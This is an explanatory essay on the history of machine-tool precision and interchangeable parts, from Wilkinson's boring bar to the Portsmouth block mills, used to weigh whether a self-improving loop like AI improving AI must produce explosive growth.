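# Machine tools that make machine tools, and what they suggest about self-reinforcing industrial growth

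## What machine tools are and the argument drawn from them

A machine tool is a powered machine that shapes metal or another rigid material by guiding a cutting, grinding or forming tool. With a hand tool such as a file, the user guides every stroke. In a machine tool, slides, screws and spindles fix the tool's path, so the shape of the part depends much less on the operator's steadiness. Machine tools shape the parts of nearly every manufactured object, either directly or by cutting the moulds, dies and machinery that produce them.

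Five types account for most of the history:

- The lathe spins the workpiece against a cutting tool and makes round parts such as shafts and screws.
- The boring mill enlarges and trues a hole that already exists, for instance the cylinder of a steam engine.
- The planer carries the workpiece back and forth under a cutting tool and leaves a long flat surface.
- The milling machine feeds the workpiece past a rotating cutter with many teeth, which cuts flats, slots and gears.
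- The grinder removes very thin layers with an abrasive wheel, on hard steel or on parts that need a very exact size.

Machinists judge a part by whether its size falls within tolerance, the amount by which it may differ from the drawing. If a drawing specifies a shaft 50 mm across with a tolerance of ±0.02 mm, inspectors accept anything from 49.98 to 50.02 mm. Economists class machine tools as capital goods, meaning the machines, buildings and equipment used to produce other things. They measure the gain from better tools as a rise in productivity, the output from each unit of input, such as parts per hour of work.

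A well-equipped shop of lathes, planers and milling machines can cut most of the metal parts that go into the same kinds of machines. In this machine-tool loop, people use machine tools to make more and better machine tools. Most capital goods cannot help to make more of themselves. A power loom, for example, weaves cloth but cannot make another loom.

### More machines and better machines

The loop has two halves that are easily confused, but one can occur without the other. The first is growth in quantity. A shop with ten lathes can spend a year turning parts for sewing machines or for ten more lathes. If it builds the lathes, it starts the next year with twenty and could in principle finish that year with forty. It would also need twice the iron castings, power and machinists, which the lathes don't supply.

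Machine tools can improve in quality without increasing in number. On a lathe that cuts screw threads, a long master screw drives the cutting tool along the work, so the lathe copies any error in its own screw into every screw it cuts. Nineteenth-century mechanics found ways to correct for the error and cut a screw more accurate than the master. A lathe fitted with the more accurate screw then cut better screws from the start, and a shop could repeat this cycle several times with only one lathe.

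People in the trade call machine tools "mother machines". Marx gave an early and careful account of the idea behind the name in *Capital Volume One* (1867). Skilled craftsmen had built the first spinning machines and steam engines largely by hand. Marx noted that this made the machines expensive, and that the number of people able to make them could grow only gradually because the work was close to an art. Railways and ocean steamers then required iron parts too large to make by hand. He wrote that industry had "to construct machines by machines", and that only then did it stand on its own feet.

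Marx named two technical conditions for making machines with machines. The first was a strong and controllable source of power, which the steam engine provided. The second was a way to produce accurate lines, planes, circles and cylinders in metal. Marx credited this to the London engineer Henry Maudslay and his slide rest, a carriage that holds the cutting tool and moves it along the work in place of the hand. That credit is too generous, because a screw-cutting lathe of about 1483 already had a slide rest, though it cut wooden screws. Marx's description of the boring machine contains a small loop, since a steam engine drove the machine and the machine was needed to make the cylinders of large steam engines.

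Marx thought the change came gradually over the first decades of the 19th century, with the giant tools for building engines arriving only in the ten years before 1866. He also thought that machinery made by machinery becomes cheaper relative to what it can do. The chapter is mainly about what machinery does to workers, and he drew no conclusion about whether the loop would speed up. His account is still useful for the growth question because it identifies the slow increase in skilled workers as a limit on machine-building, and describes machines loosening that limit without removing the need for people.

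### Steady growth and explosive growth

Whether a loop "explodes" depends on how its doubling time, the time a quantity would take to double at its current growth rate, changes. At 3% a year, each doubling of output takes about 23 years. Over two centuries, this steady growth multiplies output about 370 times.

Now suppose that the first doubling also takes 23 years but that each later one takes a quarter less time than the one before.

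| Output, as a multiple of the start | Year reached at a steady 3% | Year reached if each doubling is a quarter shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 | 23 |
| 4 | 47 | 41 |
| 8 | 70 | 54 |
| 16 | 94 | 64 |
| 32 | 117 | 72 |
| 1,024 | 234 | 89 |

The two paths are hard to tell apart for the first forty years. By year 89 the accelerating path has grown more than a thousandfold, and the other less than sixteenfold. The accelerating path's rule gives an infinite value in year 94. No real quantity can become infinite, so the rule must break down before then, and the interesting question is how much growth occurs first.

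People also call growth "explosive" if its rate is constant but many times higher than the few per cent a year of modern economies. At 30% a year, output doubles every 2.6 years, which would transform an economy within a decade even if the rate never rose.

A little algebra shows why the existence of a loop does not settle which path a system takes. Let A stand for the level of some technology, and suppose its yearly growth rate is

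g = k × A^b

where k and b are constants. If b is zero, growth is steady. If b is above zero, each doubling takes 2^(−b) times as long as the last, so doublings get shorter (b is about 0.42 in the right-hand column of the table). If b is below zero, they get longer. As long as b stays above −1, a higher A brings a larger yearly addition to A. All three cases are therefore feedback loops in the full sense, including the one that slows down.

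The same two possibilities appear in discussions of AI. The essay *the ai explosion might never happen* describes a loop in which better software lets a fixed stock of chips do more work, and the extra work goes into research that improves the software further. If the returns to that research are above a threshold, each doubling comes faster than the last, and if they are below it, each comes more slowly. Growth is steady only at the threshold itself. A loop left to itself would be unlikely to stay there for two hundred years by chance, so something outside the machine-tool loop probably helped set its pace.

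### The argument and its two conclusions

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability once AI systems do the work of improving AI. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work would design better machines, which would design better ones still. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) doubts that automated research would be sufficient for superintelligence but restates Good's idea for current systems. Reed argues that each generation of model will be better than the last at building its successor, so capabilities could soon grow exponentially. Taken literally, exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so superintelligence would arrive suddenly only if that rate were very high or rising.

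The reply from machine tools runs as follows:

1. People use machine tools to make machine tools, and since about 1800 each generation has helped to build a better one.
2. This loop has the same form as AI improving AI: the product is also a means of making the next product.
3. The machine-tool loop produced steady growth.
4. So a loop of this form does not by itself produce an explosion.

Line 4 can be read in two ways. The strong conclusion is that such loops do not explode. The weak conclusion is that a loop is not enough for an explosion, and that something else decides whether one follows. The first three premises are enough to support the weak conclusion, because a single case of steady growth refutes the claim that every self-improving loop runs away. They would support the strong conclusion only if premise 2 meant that the two loops matched in whatever fixed the growth rate (b in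 the formula above), and not just that both diagrams have an arrow leading back to the start.

Marx discusses machine tools specifically but does not argue that they could cause explosive growth. Modern writers do make that argument, but about tools, firms or systems in general. The economist Robin Hanson developed it furthest, in 2008 blog posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). He said one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first when improving the second. Aid can run in a circle, from A to B to C and back to A. When the circle is short and the aid strong, the tools improve together quickly, which Hanson called a storm of mutual improvement. Most storms soon run out, and he thought no more than three in human history had a large and lasting effect on the growth rate of the world economy.

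Hanson then imagined a company, UberTool, that asks investors to pay for such a storm in private until its tools are good enough to dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer whose team built tools for building better tools and in 1968 demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The tools had not made its members radically more productive, even at improving their tools. Hanson thought this was because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

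This is decent evidence against a small team pulling away from everyone else, but weaker evidence about the loop itself. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, the blog where the posts first appeared, pointed out that computers became a set of mutually improving tools and took over the world, mostly through the work of people other than Engelbart.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist on the other side of the debate, thought that recursivity, together with the way early gains make later ones easier, explained why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. By recursivity he meant how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for it or changes its own structure. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the term, and that he did not see AIs gaining more from past successes than human tool teams do. Their disagreement bears directly on premise 2. A new lathe becomes a resource for the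 workshop but does not change the person who designs the next lathe, whereas an AI system that improves AI would change the designer.

Hanson's description of industry displacing farming as a shift to a faster mode of growth also complicates premise 3, because machine tools were part of that shift. Steady growth at a few per cent a year was slow compared with the accelerating path in the table, but it was a sharp break from the farming economies before it. Someone can take the machine-tool loop as proof that nothing dramatic happens only by starting the comparison after that break.

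Ramez Naam, a software engineer and writer, uses Intel to argue that self-improvement does not always lead to runaway growth, because braking forces also come into play. Intel's engineers design chips on computers, better chips make better computers, and better computers take over more of the design work. Yet Intel's growth slowed as it got larger, and so did Google's, in revenue, staff and servers. Vinding (2020), in *When Machines Improve Machines*, quotes this 2010 passage at length, and Naam returned to Intel in guest posts that SelfAwarePatterns' *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014) reports with approval. His evidence fits this weak conclusion only loosely. A company can slow down because it has filled its market while its product goes on improving as fast as before, so a firm's revenue is a poor guide to the quality half of the loop.

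Vinding goes further, arguing that the newest tools, together with all the older ones, have always built the next tools, so machines that improve machines would be less of a break than they seem. Even a millionfold increase in the number of agents writing software would soon run into other limits, such as hardware production and energy. The question is then whether the whole economy can grow explosively. Vinding grants that the world's growth rate has jumped before but finds some reason for doubt in recent trends, so he leans towards the strong conclusion without asserting it. François Chollet, an AI researcher, leans the same way in an interview clip, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*. He thinks recursive self-improvement is real but typically not explosive, because no system exists in isolation and improving one part turns another into the bottleneck.

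"Typically" is an important qualifier there, because how quickly a bottleneck appears and how hard it is to widen depend on what the loop needs from outside itself. The thread under Hanson's post lists what the industrial case requires. To create the next industrial technology you need the last one, and also coal, iron, water power, workers, food for the workers, land for factories, engineers and inventors. Machine tools could make some of these cheaper, especially iron parts, but they could not produce engineers.

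## How a machine tool can make one more accurate than itself

Machining became far more accurate between the 1770s, when a steam-engine cylinder could be nearly a centimetre out of round, and the 1850s, when good workshops fitted small parts to within a few thousandths of a millimetre. Simply copying machines would have made accuracy worse, because a lathe passes its own faults to whatever it turns. If the slide under the cutting tool wanders by a tenth of a millimetre, the shaft will be too thick or too thin at that point. A second lathe built from such shafts would have the first lathe's faults and some of its own, a third would be worse again, and a shop that carried on like this would eventually make nothing usable.

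In some machines, the geometry of the motion keeps an error from reaching the work. When an error does get through, a patient mechanic can often find and remove it, even without a better example to copy. The pessimistic argument is therefore wrong to assume that a machine passes on its errors in full and that nobody removes them afterwards.

### Wilkinson's boring bar

James Watt, a Scottish instrument maker, worked out his improved steam engine within a few days in 1765, then spent ten years failing to build a full-sized one that would sell. His main difficulty was keeping the piston tight in the cylinder, according to *English and American tool builders* (Roe, 1916). Watt packed the gap with cork, oiled rags and old hats, but steam still escaped. At its worst place, one 18-inch cylinder was three-eighths of an inch (9.5 mm) wider in one direction than in another. The engineer John Smeaton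 saw the engine and reported that neither the tools nor the workmen existed to make it precisely enough.

Smeaton had designed one of the best boring mills of the time, for the Carron ironworks in 1769. Its cutters sat on a head at the end of a long, thin bar that had no firm support inside the cylinder. According to the Science Museum Group's catalogue entry for *Working model of Smeaton's boring mill, 1770*, the head's own weight made it cut mainly along the bottom, and only the casting guided it. Because the cutters followed the surface they were meant to correct, a crooked casting gave a crooked bore.

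In 1774 the ironmaster John Wilkinson, who bored cannon at Bersham in Wales, ran a heavier bar through the cylinder and supported it at both ends. The cutter head turned with the bar and travelled along it. Two years later Watt's partner, Matthew Boulton, wrote that one of Wilkinson's 50-inch cylinders was nowhere off by as much as the thickness of an old shilling, roughly 1 mm. Watt promised Smeaton a 72-inch cylinder accurate to within the thickness of a thin sixpence. These figures are rough, and both men were selling engines. Even so, the error had fallen from about 2% of the diameter to about 0.1%.

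Wilkinson's bar could be less accurate than the holes it bored. Suppose it was bowed, so that its middle sat 1 mm off the straight line between its two bearings. A cutter at the middle would still stay a fixed distance from that line as the bar turned, so it would cut a true circle. The bow could make the bore up to 2 mm wider or narrower in the middle than at the ends, but it couldn't make the bore oval or bend its axis. The roundness came from the turning motion, which needs only two steady bearings. No part of the mill was as large or as round as the finished cylinder.

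The weight of the bar helped too. Where a casting bulges inwards, the tool cuts deeper and the extra force bends the bar away, so part of the bulge survives. If the bar is stiff enough that only a tenth survives each pass, a casting 5 mm out of true comes down to 0.5 mm after one pass, 0.05 mm after two and 0.005 mm after three, unless the bearings or the tool limit the accuracy first. Wilkinson's mill took two roughing cuts and a finishing cut. The Science Museum's *Cast iron boring bar and boring head* is a set of parts said to come from this mill. According to its catalogue entry, the success of Boulton and Watt's engine depended on the mill.

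### Maudslay's slide rest and lead screw

Turning took longer to change. The most common lathes of the eighteenth century were nearly useless for cutting metal. A cord ran from a treadle, around the work and up to a springy pole on the ceiling, so the work spun one way and then the other. The turner pressed a hand-held tool against it each time it turned towards him.

Henry Maudslay trained as a blacksmith and ran the London shop of the lock-maker Joseph Bramah before opening his own in 1797. Bramah's locks required better work than his most skilled men could do by hand, so he and Maudslay built machines to make them, including a lathe with a slide rest. With the tool on a slide, the straightness of a shaft depends on the straightness of the slide. A mechanic has to make the slide straight once, slowly and carefully, and then every shaft the lathe turns benefits.

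Maudslay applied the same principle to the master screw, or lead screw, of a screw-cutting lathe. Battison's *Screw-Thread Cutting by the Master-Screw Method since 1480* traces the device from the fifteenth century. Maudslay linked the lead screw to the work through interchangeable gears. His lathe of about 1800 had a lead screw with 30 threads to the inch and 28 gear wheels with 15 to 50 teeth each. If the gears made the lead screw turn half as fast as the work, the lathe cut 60 threads to the inch, and other pairs of wheels gave other threads. One excellent screw could now produce many different ones, so it was worth spending months on making it.

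The finest screw from these lathes that Roe describes was 5 feet long and 2 inches thick, with 50 threads to the inch. Its nut was 12 inches long, so it engaged 600 threads. Instrument makers used the screw to mark out scales for astronomy, with divisions so fine that they were visible only under a microscope.

None of this accounts for the first straight slide, or for the first good screw.

### Flat surfaces from three rough plates

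A mechanic can test one cast-iron plate against another by coating the first thinly with red ochre and oil and laying the second on top. The colour transfers where the two touch. He scrapes down those high spots with a hard steel blade and repeats the test until the colour spreads evenly over both plates. The plates now fit, but they may not be flat. According to the Science Museum Group's catalogue entry for *Two Whitworth surface plates 6" x 4" in box*, a convex plate and a concave one can also fit together and appear flat.

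A third plate removes the ambiguity. Let a, b and c be the heights of plates A, B and C above a true plane at some point, with hollows counted as negative. Two plates fit face to face if every bump on one meets an equal hollow on the other, so three plates that fit in every pairing must satisfy

- a + b = 0
- b + c = 0
- a + c = 0

The first two equations give a = −b = c. Putting c = a into the third gives 2a = 0, so a, b and c are all zero. The same holds at every point, so all three plates are flat. With only plates A and B, there is only the first equation, and a dome with a = 5 and a bowl with b = −5 satisfy it.

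Charles Holtzapffel, a London lathe maker, described the procedure in a manual of the 1840s. In *Instructions For Originating Straight Edges And Trial Plates Or Planometers*, he tells the mechanic to choose the two plates that seem to have the same kind of error and reduce both equally until they fit. The mechanic then fits the third plate to one of the pair and tries it against the other, which shows whether the first two are flat or only fit each other. If they are not flat, he takes the two plates that are now alike and starts again.

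Nobody can take exactly equal amounts off two plates by eye, but the method still works when the amounts are unequal. Suppose all three plates start with a 100-micrometre (0.1 mm) bulge in the middle, and the mechanic always takes 60% of the excess from one plate and 40% from the other when he means to take half from each.

| Height of the middle, in micrometres | Plate A | Plate B | Plate C |
|---|---|---|---|
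| At the start | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| A and B scraped to fit, then C fitted to A | −20 | +20 | +20 |
| B and C scraped to fit, then A fitted to B | +4 | −4 | +4 |
| A and C scraped to fit, then B fitted to A | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 |

Each round divides the error by five, although the mechanic's judgement never improves. No plate in the shop is flat to begin with, and he never has to measure a micrometre, because the colour magnifies the error. In practice, the thickness of the colour film limits how small the error can get. Holtzapffel also warned that the work was tedious, since one scrape that is too deep means lowering the rest of the surface to match.

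The process can start with simple materials and tools. *Instructions For Originating Straight Edges And Trial Plates*, the preceding part of the manual, begins with three pieces of straight-grained mahogany and tools that any joiner owns.

### The twist that passes the test

The algebra above leaves out the fact that turning a plate face down swaps its left and right, so a point near the left edge of A meets a point near the right edge of B. As a result, one family of curved shapes goes undetected.

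In *Whitworth's Method of Generating Accurate Surfaces*, Ash uses three square sheets of paper to show how three plates can all fit one another without being flat. The upper left and lower right corners of each sheet are marked H for high, and the other two L for low, so each sheet represents a plate with a slight twist, shaped like a saddle. When any sheet is folded over onto any other, as if closing a book, every H lands on an L, and the plates fit. If the mechanic then turns one plate of each pair by 90 degrees, high corners meet high corners and the marking colour shows up only there.

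Ash looked for a more complicated saddle that would pass both the three pairings and a quarter turn and didn't find one, but such shapes exist. If x and y are distances from the centre of the plate, the simple twist has height xy, and a surface with height xy(x² − y²) passes both tests. A turn of 45 degrees would expose it, and so would sliding one plate a little way across the other, because the bumps would move off their hollows. Sliding does not expose the simple twist, which still fits after a small tilt, so a mechanic needs both turning and sliding. Together they leave only flat plates. The machining-history site CircuitousRoot recommends a 1970 manual by Wayne Moore, whose firm built some of the most accurate machine tools of the twentieth century, to anyone who thinks that three matching plates are enough to prove flatness.

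Engineers usually call this Whitworth's method, after Joseph Whitworth, a toolmaker who worked for Maudslay before setting up in Manchester. James Nasmyth, another of Maudslay's men, remembered that plates made in threes lay on the benches in Maudslay's shop for daily use, and called the technique an old mechanical "dodge". Whitworth's contribution was probably to finish the plates by scraping. Mechanics had ground them together with abrasive powder, which spreads uncontrollably and can't correct one particular spot. In an account reprinted by Grace's Guide, a reference site on British industry, Whitworth says his first step was to abandon grinding for scraping. Nasmyth mentioned scrapers at Maudslay's, but he arrived there four or five years after Whitworth, so Roe suspects that Whitworth had introduced them.

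### Better screws from worse ones

Maudslay made his first lead screws without copying an earlier screw. He mounted a cylinder of wood, tin or brass between centres and pressed a hardened, crescent-shaped knife against it at a small angle. As the cylinder turned, the knife cut into it and moved along its length, and a cutter followed to form the thread.

The knife's advance in each turn equals the circumference of the cylinder times the tangent of the knife's angle. On a cylinder 50 mm across, an angle of 0.73 degrees gives a thread that advances 2 mm per turn. An angle wrong by a hundredth of a degree would make the advance about 1.4% too long or too short, but the error would be the same in every turn, and uniform errors are the easiest to correct. Replacing two equal gears with a pair of 70 and 71 teeth removes almost all of it. Maudslay made hundreds of screws this way and picked the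 best for his lathe. Picking the best of many screws can give a more accurate one than the process typically makes, as long as someone can tell which is best.

Averaging is one way to reduce uneven errors. According to *Maudslay's Methods Of Originating Screws*, Maudslay sometimes ran two guide screws side by side, joined their nuts with a bar and mounted the tool at the bar's midpoint. If at some position one nut is 8 micrometres too far along and the other is 4 micrometres short, the tool is only 2 micrometres too far along.

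A long nut averages out the errors of the many screw threads it grips. If each thread is out of place by about 5 micrometres, at random, the average over n threads is typically out by 5 divided by the square root of n, so a nut that grips 600 threads would be out by about 0.2 micrometres. This is the best case, because neighbouring threads tend to share their errors, and the threads have to give slightly or wear in, since a perfectly rigid nut would rest on the few highest ones. Averaging also can't remove an error that all the threads share. If the whole screw is stretched by one part in ten thousand, the tool is 30 micrometres out after 300 mm of travel, however long the nut is.

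Correcting a measured error also removes the stretch. The machinist compares the lathe's lead screw with a trusted scale, records its error at each position, and shifts the tool by the opposite amount while cutting the new screw. The numbers below are invented but reasonable for a good nineteenth-century shop.

| Position along the screw | Measured error of the old screw | Shift given to the tool | Error left in the new screw |
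|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mm | +12 micrometres | −12 | +1 |
| 200 mm | +19 micrometres | −19 | −2 |
| 300 mm | +31 micrometres | −31 | +2 |

The new screw is out by at most 2 micrometres, compared with 31 for the old one. The remaining error comes from mistakes in measurement and from looseness in the lathe that varies between runs. Fitting the new screw to the lathe and repeating the cycle would gain almost nothing because the same errors would recur, so making a more accurate screw requires more accurate measurement.

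A crude part can make this shift precisely because the screw greatly reduces the part's movement. On a lead screw that advances 2 mm per turn, a mechanic can attach a lever 100 mm long to the nut and let its end ride along a shaped metal strip. If the strip lifts the end of the lever by 1 mm, the nut turns slightly and moves the tool by about 3 micrometres, some three hundred times less. A strip filed to the nearest tenth of a millimetre therefore places the tool to the nearest third of a micrometre.

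By the 1880s this was established practice. The ninth edition of the Encyclopædia Britannica reports that William Rogers of the Harvard observatory moved the lathe tool to counteract errors in the lathe's screw, then partly ground the new screw to remove local faults. It describes making a yard-long screw with errors under a thousandth of an inch (25 micrometres) as "not difficult", and recommends grinding for the highest accuracy. A long, tight nut also serves as a test, because it will not move freely along a screw whose threads are uneven.

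### Measuring what the machine got wrong

Maudslay kept a bench micrometer, a measuring device with two flat jaws and a fine screw between them, which he called "The Lord Chancellor" because it settled disputes. Its scale was marked in tenths of an inch and its dial had a hundred divisions, so if one turn moved the jaw a tenth of an inch, each division stood for a thousandth. Nasmyth also gave a thousandth of an inch as an example of what it could show. Some later accounts say it could measure a ten-thousandth, which would mean reading a tenth of a division by eye.

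Whitworth changed how people measured by comparing the distance between the two ends of a bar by touch. With a ruler, the user has to judge by eye whether an edge lines up with a mark, and the mark itself has a width. In 1856 he told the Institution of Mechanical Engineers that workmen found it easier to work to a ten-thousandth of an inch from end gauges than to a hundredth from the lines on a two-foot rule. Parts made to such gauges in different rooms could fit each other, which is the basis of interchangeable parts.

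At the same meeting Whitworth showed a machine that detected differences of a millionth of an inch (0.025 micrometres). A wheel with 200 teeth turned a screw with 20 threads to the inch, and each full turn of a dial with 250 divisions moved the wheel by one tooth. One division on the dial therefore moved the screw by 1/20 × 1/200 × 1/250 of an inch, or one millionth. To find the moment of contact, Whitworth held a small loose piece between two parallel faces by friction alone and watched for the point at which it dropped.

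The machine could detect a difference in length of a millionth of an inch, but its absolute accuracy was about 0.5 micrometres, twenty times worse. Steel grows by about 11.5 parts in a million for each degree Celsius, so a one-inch bar that warms by a tenth of a degree grows by more than the smallest difference the machine could detect.

From 1896 the Swedish toolmaker Carl Edvard Johansson developed gauge blocks, small hardened steel blocks with very flat, parallel ends. The ends are so smooth that the blocks cling together when slid onto one another, and a set of about a hundred can make up thousands of lengths. Workshops could now check their own gauges against a set of blocks and send the blocks away to be checked.

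The last link in that chain is light. An interferometer splits a beam in two, sends the halves along separate paths and recombines them. Each time a mirror in one path moves by half a wavelength, the combined light goes from bright to dark and back. With the red laser light that machine builders commonly use, each cycle corresponds to 0.32 micrometres of movement, and electronics can divide that interval much further. Albert Michelson measured the metre in wavelengths of light in the 1890s, and since 1983 the metre has been defined by the speed of light.

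A wavelength of light is the same in every workshop, and no machine tool had to make it, so the loop in accuracy took its final standard of length from physics. The instruments that read this standard still depended on the workshop. *The testing of plane surfaces* (1912) states that making plates in threes is the only way to originate a true plane, and that standard measuring machines and Michelson's interferometer both depend on slides scraped or lapped flat (lapping is rubbing with a fine abrasive).

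### How much of the work was done by hand

Machines took over the heavy part of the job first. Holtzapffel notes that a mechanic without a planer had to chip the plates all over with a chisel and file them roughly before the accurate work could start. A planer could do this and leave a surface close to flat, but the last few hundredths of a millimetre still came off by hand. An 1877 engraving in the Royal Society's *Scraping a surface plate* shows a workman pressing the edge of the tool on the metal with one hand and moving it back and forth over a small area with the other, taking off very little each time.

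The men who improved the machines were exceptionally skilled at working metal by hand. Maudslay's colleagues admired him most when he was using an 18-inch file, and Nasmyth said that in a few strokes Maudslay could file a surface so flat that checking it against a standard plate revealed no fault. When Whitworth set out to make better plates than the ones in Maudslay's shop, his fellow workmen laughed at him for attempting the impossible.

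According to CircuitousRoot, the finest machine slides have been made by hand scraping since the early nineteenth century. Its bibliography includes an 1898 letter to the magazine *American Machinist* defending scraping, so some shops were evidently trying to do without it by then. Later builders replaced much of the scraping with precision grinding, but builders of the most accurate machines continued to scrape by hand.

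People made each better machine tool, using the old machine for the rough work and the three-plate test, the corrected screw and the gauge for the rest. This weakens the idea of a loop that runs without people, but the machines still helped. A better planer left less metal to scrape, and one excellent plate or screw could serve a shop for years. Holtzapffel advised setting the best plate carefully aside, because copying a good standard is far less trouble than making one from scratch. Each advance took a lot of skilled work, but most of that work did not have to be repeated for every machine that followed.

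The number of people who could do this work grew more slowly. Roe traces much of English toolmaking through one line of teachers and pupils. Maudslay worked for Bramah, and Joseph Clement, Richard Roberts, Whitworth and Nasmyth all worked for Maudslay. Each of these four took the standards and methods of Maudslay's shop with him when he left.

### Accuracy from the 1770s to the 2020s

Accuracy figures from different periods rarely measure the same thing, so the table says what each one refers to.

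| Date | Object | Error in micrometres | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1774 | Watt's 18-inch cylinder | 9,500 | Longest diameter minus shortest |
| 1776 | Wilkinson's 50-inch cylinder | about 1,000 | Boulton's estimate, with a coin |
| By 1831 | Maudslay's bench micrometer | 25 | Smallest difference on the dial |
| 1856 | Work fitted to Whitworth's gauges | 2.5 | Whitworth's claim for workshops |
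| 1880s | Screw a yard long | 25 | Largest error along its length |
| 1983 | Lathe for mirrors up to 1.6 m across, Lawrence Livermore laboratory | about 0.03 | Design target, averaged over the surface |
| 2020s | Ordinary computer-controlled milling machine | about 5 | Typical error in placing the tool |
| 2020s | Diamond-tipped lathe cutting a small lens | about 0.1 | Error in the lens's shape |

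The 1776 and 1983 rows are the fairest to compare because the two objects are of similar size. The error fell by a factor of roughly 30,000 in 207 years, or by half about every 14 years on average. Two end points can't show whether the pace was steady.

In 1983 the Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi published the best-known chart of machining accuracy in the twentieth century. It has three falling lines on a logarithmic scale, for normal, precision and ultra-precision machining. Extended to 2000, they reach about 1, 0.01 and 0.001 micrometres. The lowest line covers processes that remove material with ion or electron beams as well as cutting tools. The projection for normal machining looks optimistic compared with the 2020s rows of the table.

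The table also shows that much of the progress since Whitworth has consisted of making exceptional accuracy routine, which is not apparent from the record figures alone. Whitworth's 2.5 micrometres in 1856 came from skilled fitters working on small parts with good gauges. An ordinary milling machine with one operator now comes close to that all day, on parts of many shapes.

### The physical limits

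Heat is the most common obstacle. A steel slide a metre long grows by 11.5 micrometres if it warms by one degree, so keeping its length within 0.1 micrometres means keeping its temperature within about a hundredth of a degree. Motors, bearings, cutting and the operator's body all give off heat. Builders make scales and mirrors from glass ceramics that expand over a hundred times less than steel, but the workpiece is usually still metal.

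Cutting forces also cause errors by pushing the tool off its path. If a machine deflects by 1 micrometre for every 100 newtons (the weight of about 10 kg), an ordinary cut can move the tool by several micrometres. Whitworth's machines had hollow, box-shaped frames with far more metal than earlier ones, which made them stiffer and also allowed heavier cuts. Lighter finishing cuts reduce the force, but a tool can't cleanly remove a layer much thinner than its own rounded edge, and even a diamond edge is some tens of nanometres (thousandths of a micrometre) across.

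Small tilts also cause errors when the scale that measures the tool's position lies to one side of the tool. If the scale is 200 mm away, a tilt of one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) puts the tool almost 1 micrometre from where the scale indicates. Designers try to place the scale in line with the cut, but the shape of the machine doesn't always allow it.

The size of atoms sets a limit below all of these. Atoms in iron sit about 0.25 nanometres apart, so Taniguchi's lowest figure for 2000 is about four atoms wide. A surface's average shape can be more accurate than that, and makers of mirrors for chip-printing machines use ion beams to correct them to well below a nanometre. But a single step on a surface can't be smaller than an atom. A lathe accurate to 0.1 micrometres has between eight and nine halvings left before its error is one atom wide, which would take about 120 years at one halving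 every 14 years. Atoms set no comparable limit on the number of machine tools, so the two halves of the loop face very different limits.

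## Interchangeable parts and the machines built to make them

In 1800, a gunsmith finished a musket lock with a file. The parts came slightly too large, and he filed each one down until it fitted the others. The finished parts fitted only that lock, so when a spring broke, a smith had to file a new one for that particular gun. Interchangeable parts are so nearly alike that any one fits any assembly, which removes the need for this filing. If builders could make machine tools from such parts, using them to make more machine tools would take far fewer skilled workers.

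### How tolerances replace the file

A fitter can file a pin until it turns freely in its hole, perhaps with a gap of 0.02 mm, without knowing the size of either piece. A factory that wants to do without the fitter has to set size limits in advance. If it accepts holes from 10.00 to 10.03 mm and pins from 9.95 to 9.98 mm, the gap ranges from 0.02 to 0.08 mm, so any pin turns in any hole. Most pairs are looser than the fitter's, and the only way to tighten them is to make the parts to smaller tolerances.

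To keep thousands of parts within such limits, factories split the work into operations and gave each its own equipment. One machine might be set up once and then mill only a single slot. A fixture clamps every workpiece in the same position under the cutter. An inspector then checks the cut with a gauge, which usually has two gaps. A good part fits through the wider gap but not the narrower one, so the inspector can sort parts without reading a scale.

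The fixtures also have to hold the part by the same reference surface, which gunmakers called a bearing point, so that errors don't add up. Suppose a part needs six cuts and each can be 0.02 mm out of place. If the operators position each cut from the surface left by the one before, the sixth can be 0.12 mm out. If all six fixtures use the same bearing point, no cut is more than 0.02 mm out.

Making the fixtures and gauges takes at least as much skill as filing a lock, but the toolmaker does it once for thousands of parts, whereas the fitter starts again with every gun. How profitable the system is therefore depends mostly on how many identical parts the factory sells.

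French gunmakers made interchangeable parts without power-driven machines. In 1723 Guillaume Deschamps took fifty flintlocks apart in front of witnesses and made fifty working locks from the mixed pieces. By 1727 he had made 660 locks that inspectors judged interchangeable, but an extract in the Open University's *Introducing engineering* puts their cost at five times the going price. Deschamps expected to make 5,000 more at a twentieth of the going price by dividing the work among specialists with gauges and filing guides. Honoré Blanc repeated the demonstration with 25 locks in 1785. His men still shaped the parts by hand, checking them against a master pattern.

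### The Portsmouth block mills

A dockyard was the first place where machines took over a whole sequence of operations. A large warship needed over a thousand pulley blocks to work its sails, and during the Napoleonic Wars the Royal Navy bought about 100,000 a year, according to the Science Museum Group's *Original coaking machine, installed at Portsmouth*. The French-born engineer Marc Brunel designed a set of machines to make the blocks, and Maudslay built the machines.

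The dockyard installed 45 machines of 22 types between 1803 and 1805 and drove them with two 30-horsepower steam engines. Circular saws cut up the timber, and other machines bored it, cut the slot for the wheel, shaped the outside and turned the pin. The coaking machine was used only to cut a recess in the wheel for its metal bush. By September 1807 the mills could make all the blocks the Navy needed, and in 1808 they made 130,000.

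With Brunel's block-making machinery, ten unskilled operators replaced about a hundred skilled men, according to the Linda Hall Library's *Henry Maudslay*, though other accounts give 110. These figures probably overstate the gain, because the Navy was already buying machine-made blocks. The Encyclopaedia Britannica's 1823 article *Block-Machinery* describes how Walter Taylor of Southampton patented improvements in 1781, shaped blocks with water-powered machinery and supplied nearly the whole Navy. Even so, the Navy recovered its outlay on Brunel's machinery in about three years, and the dockyard's output on it peaked at 140,000 blocks in 1854.

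The mills had two advantages over most other factories. Their single customer wanted the same article every year, and they made it from wood, which is easier to cut than iron and tolerates a looser fit. But none of their 45 machines could make another machine, so the mills could not continue the loop.

### Blanchard's gunstocks

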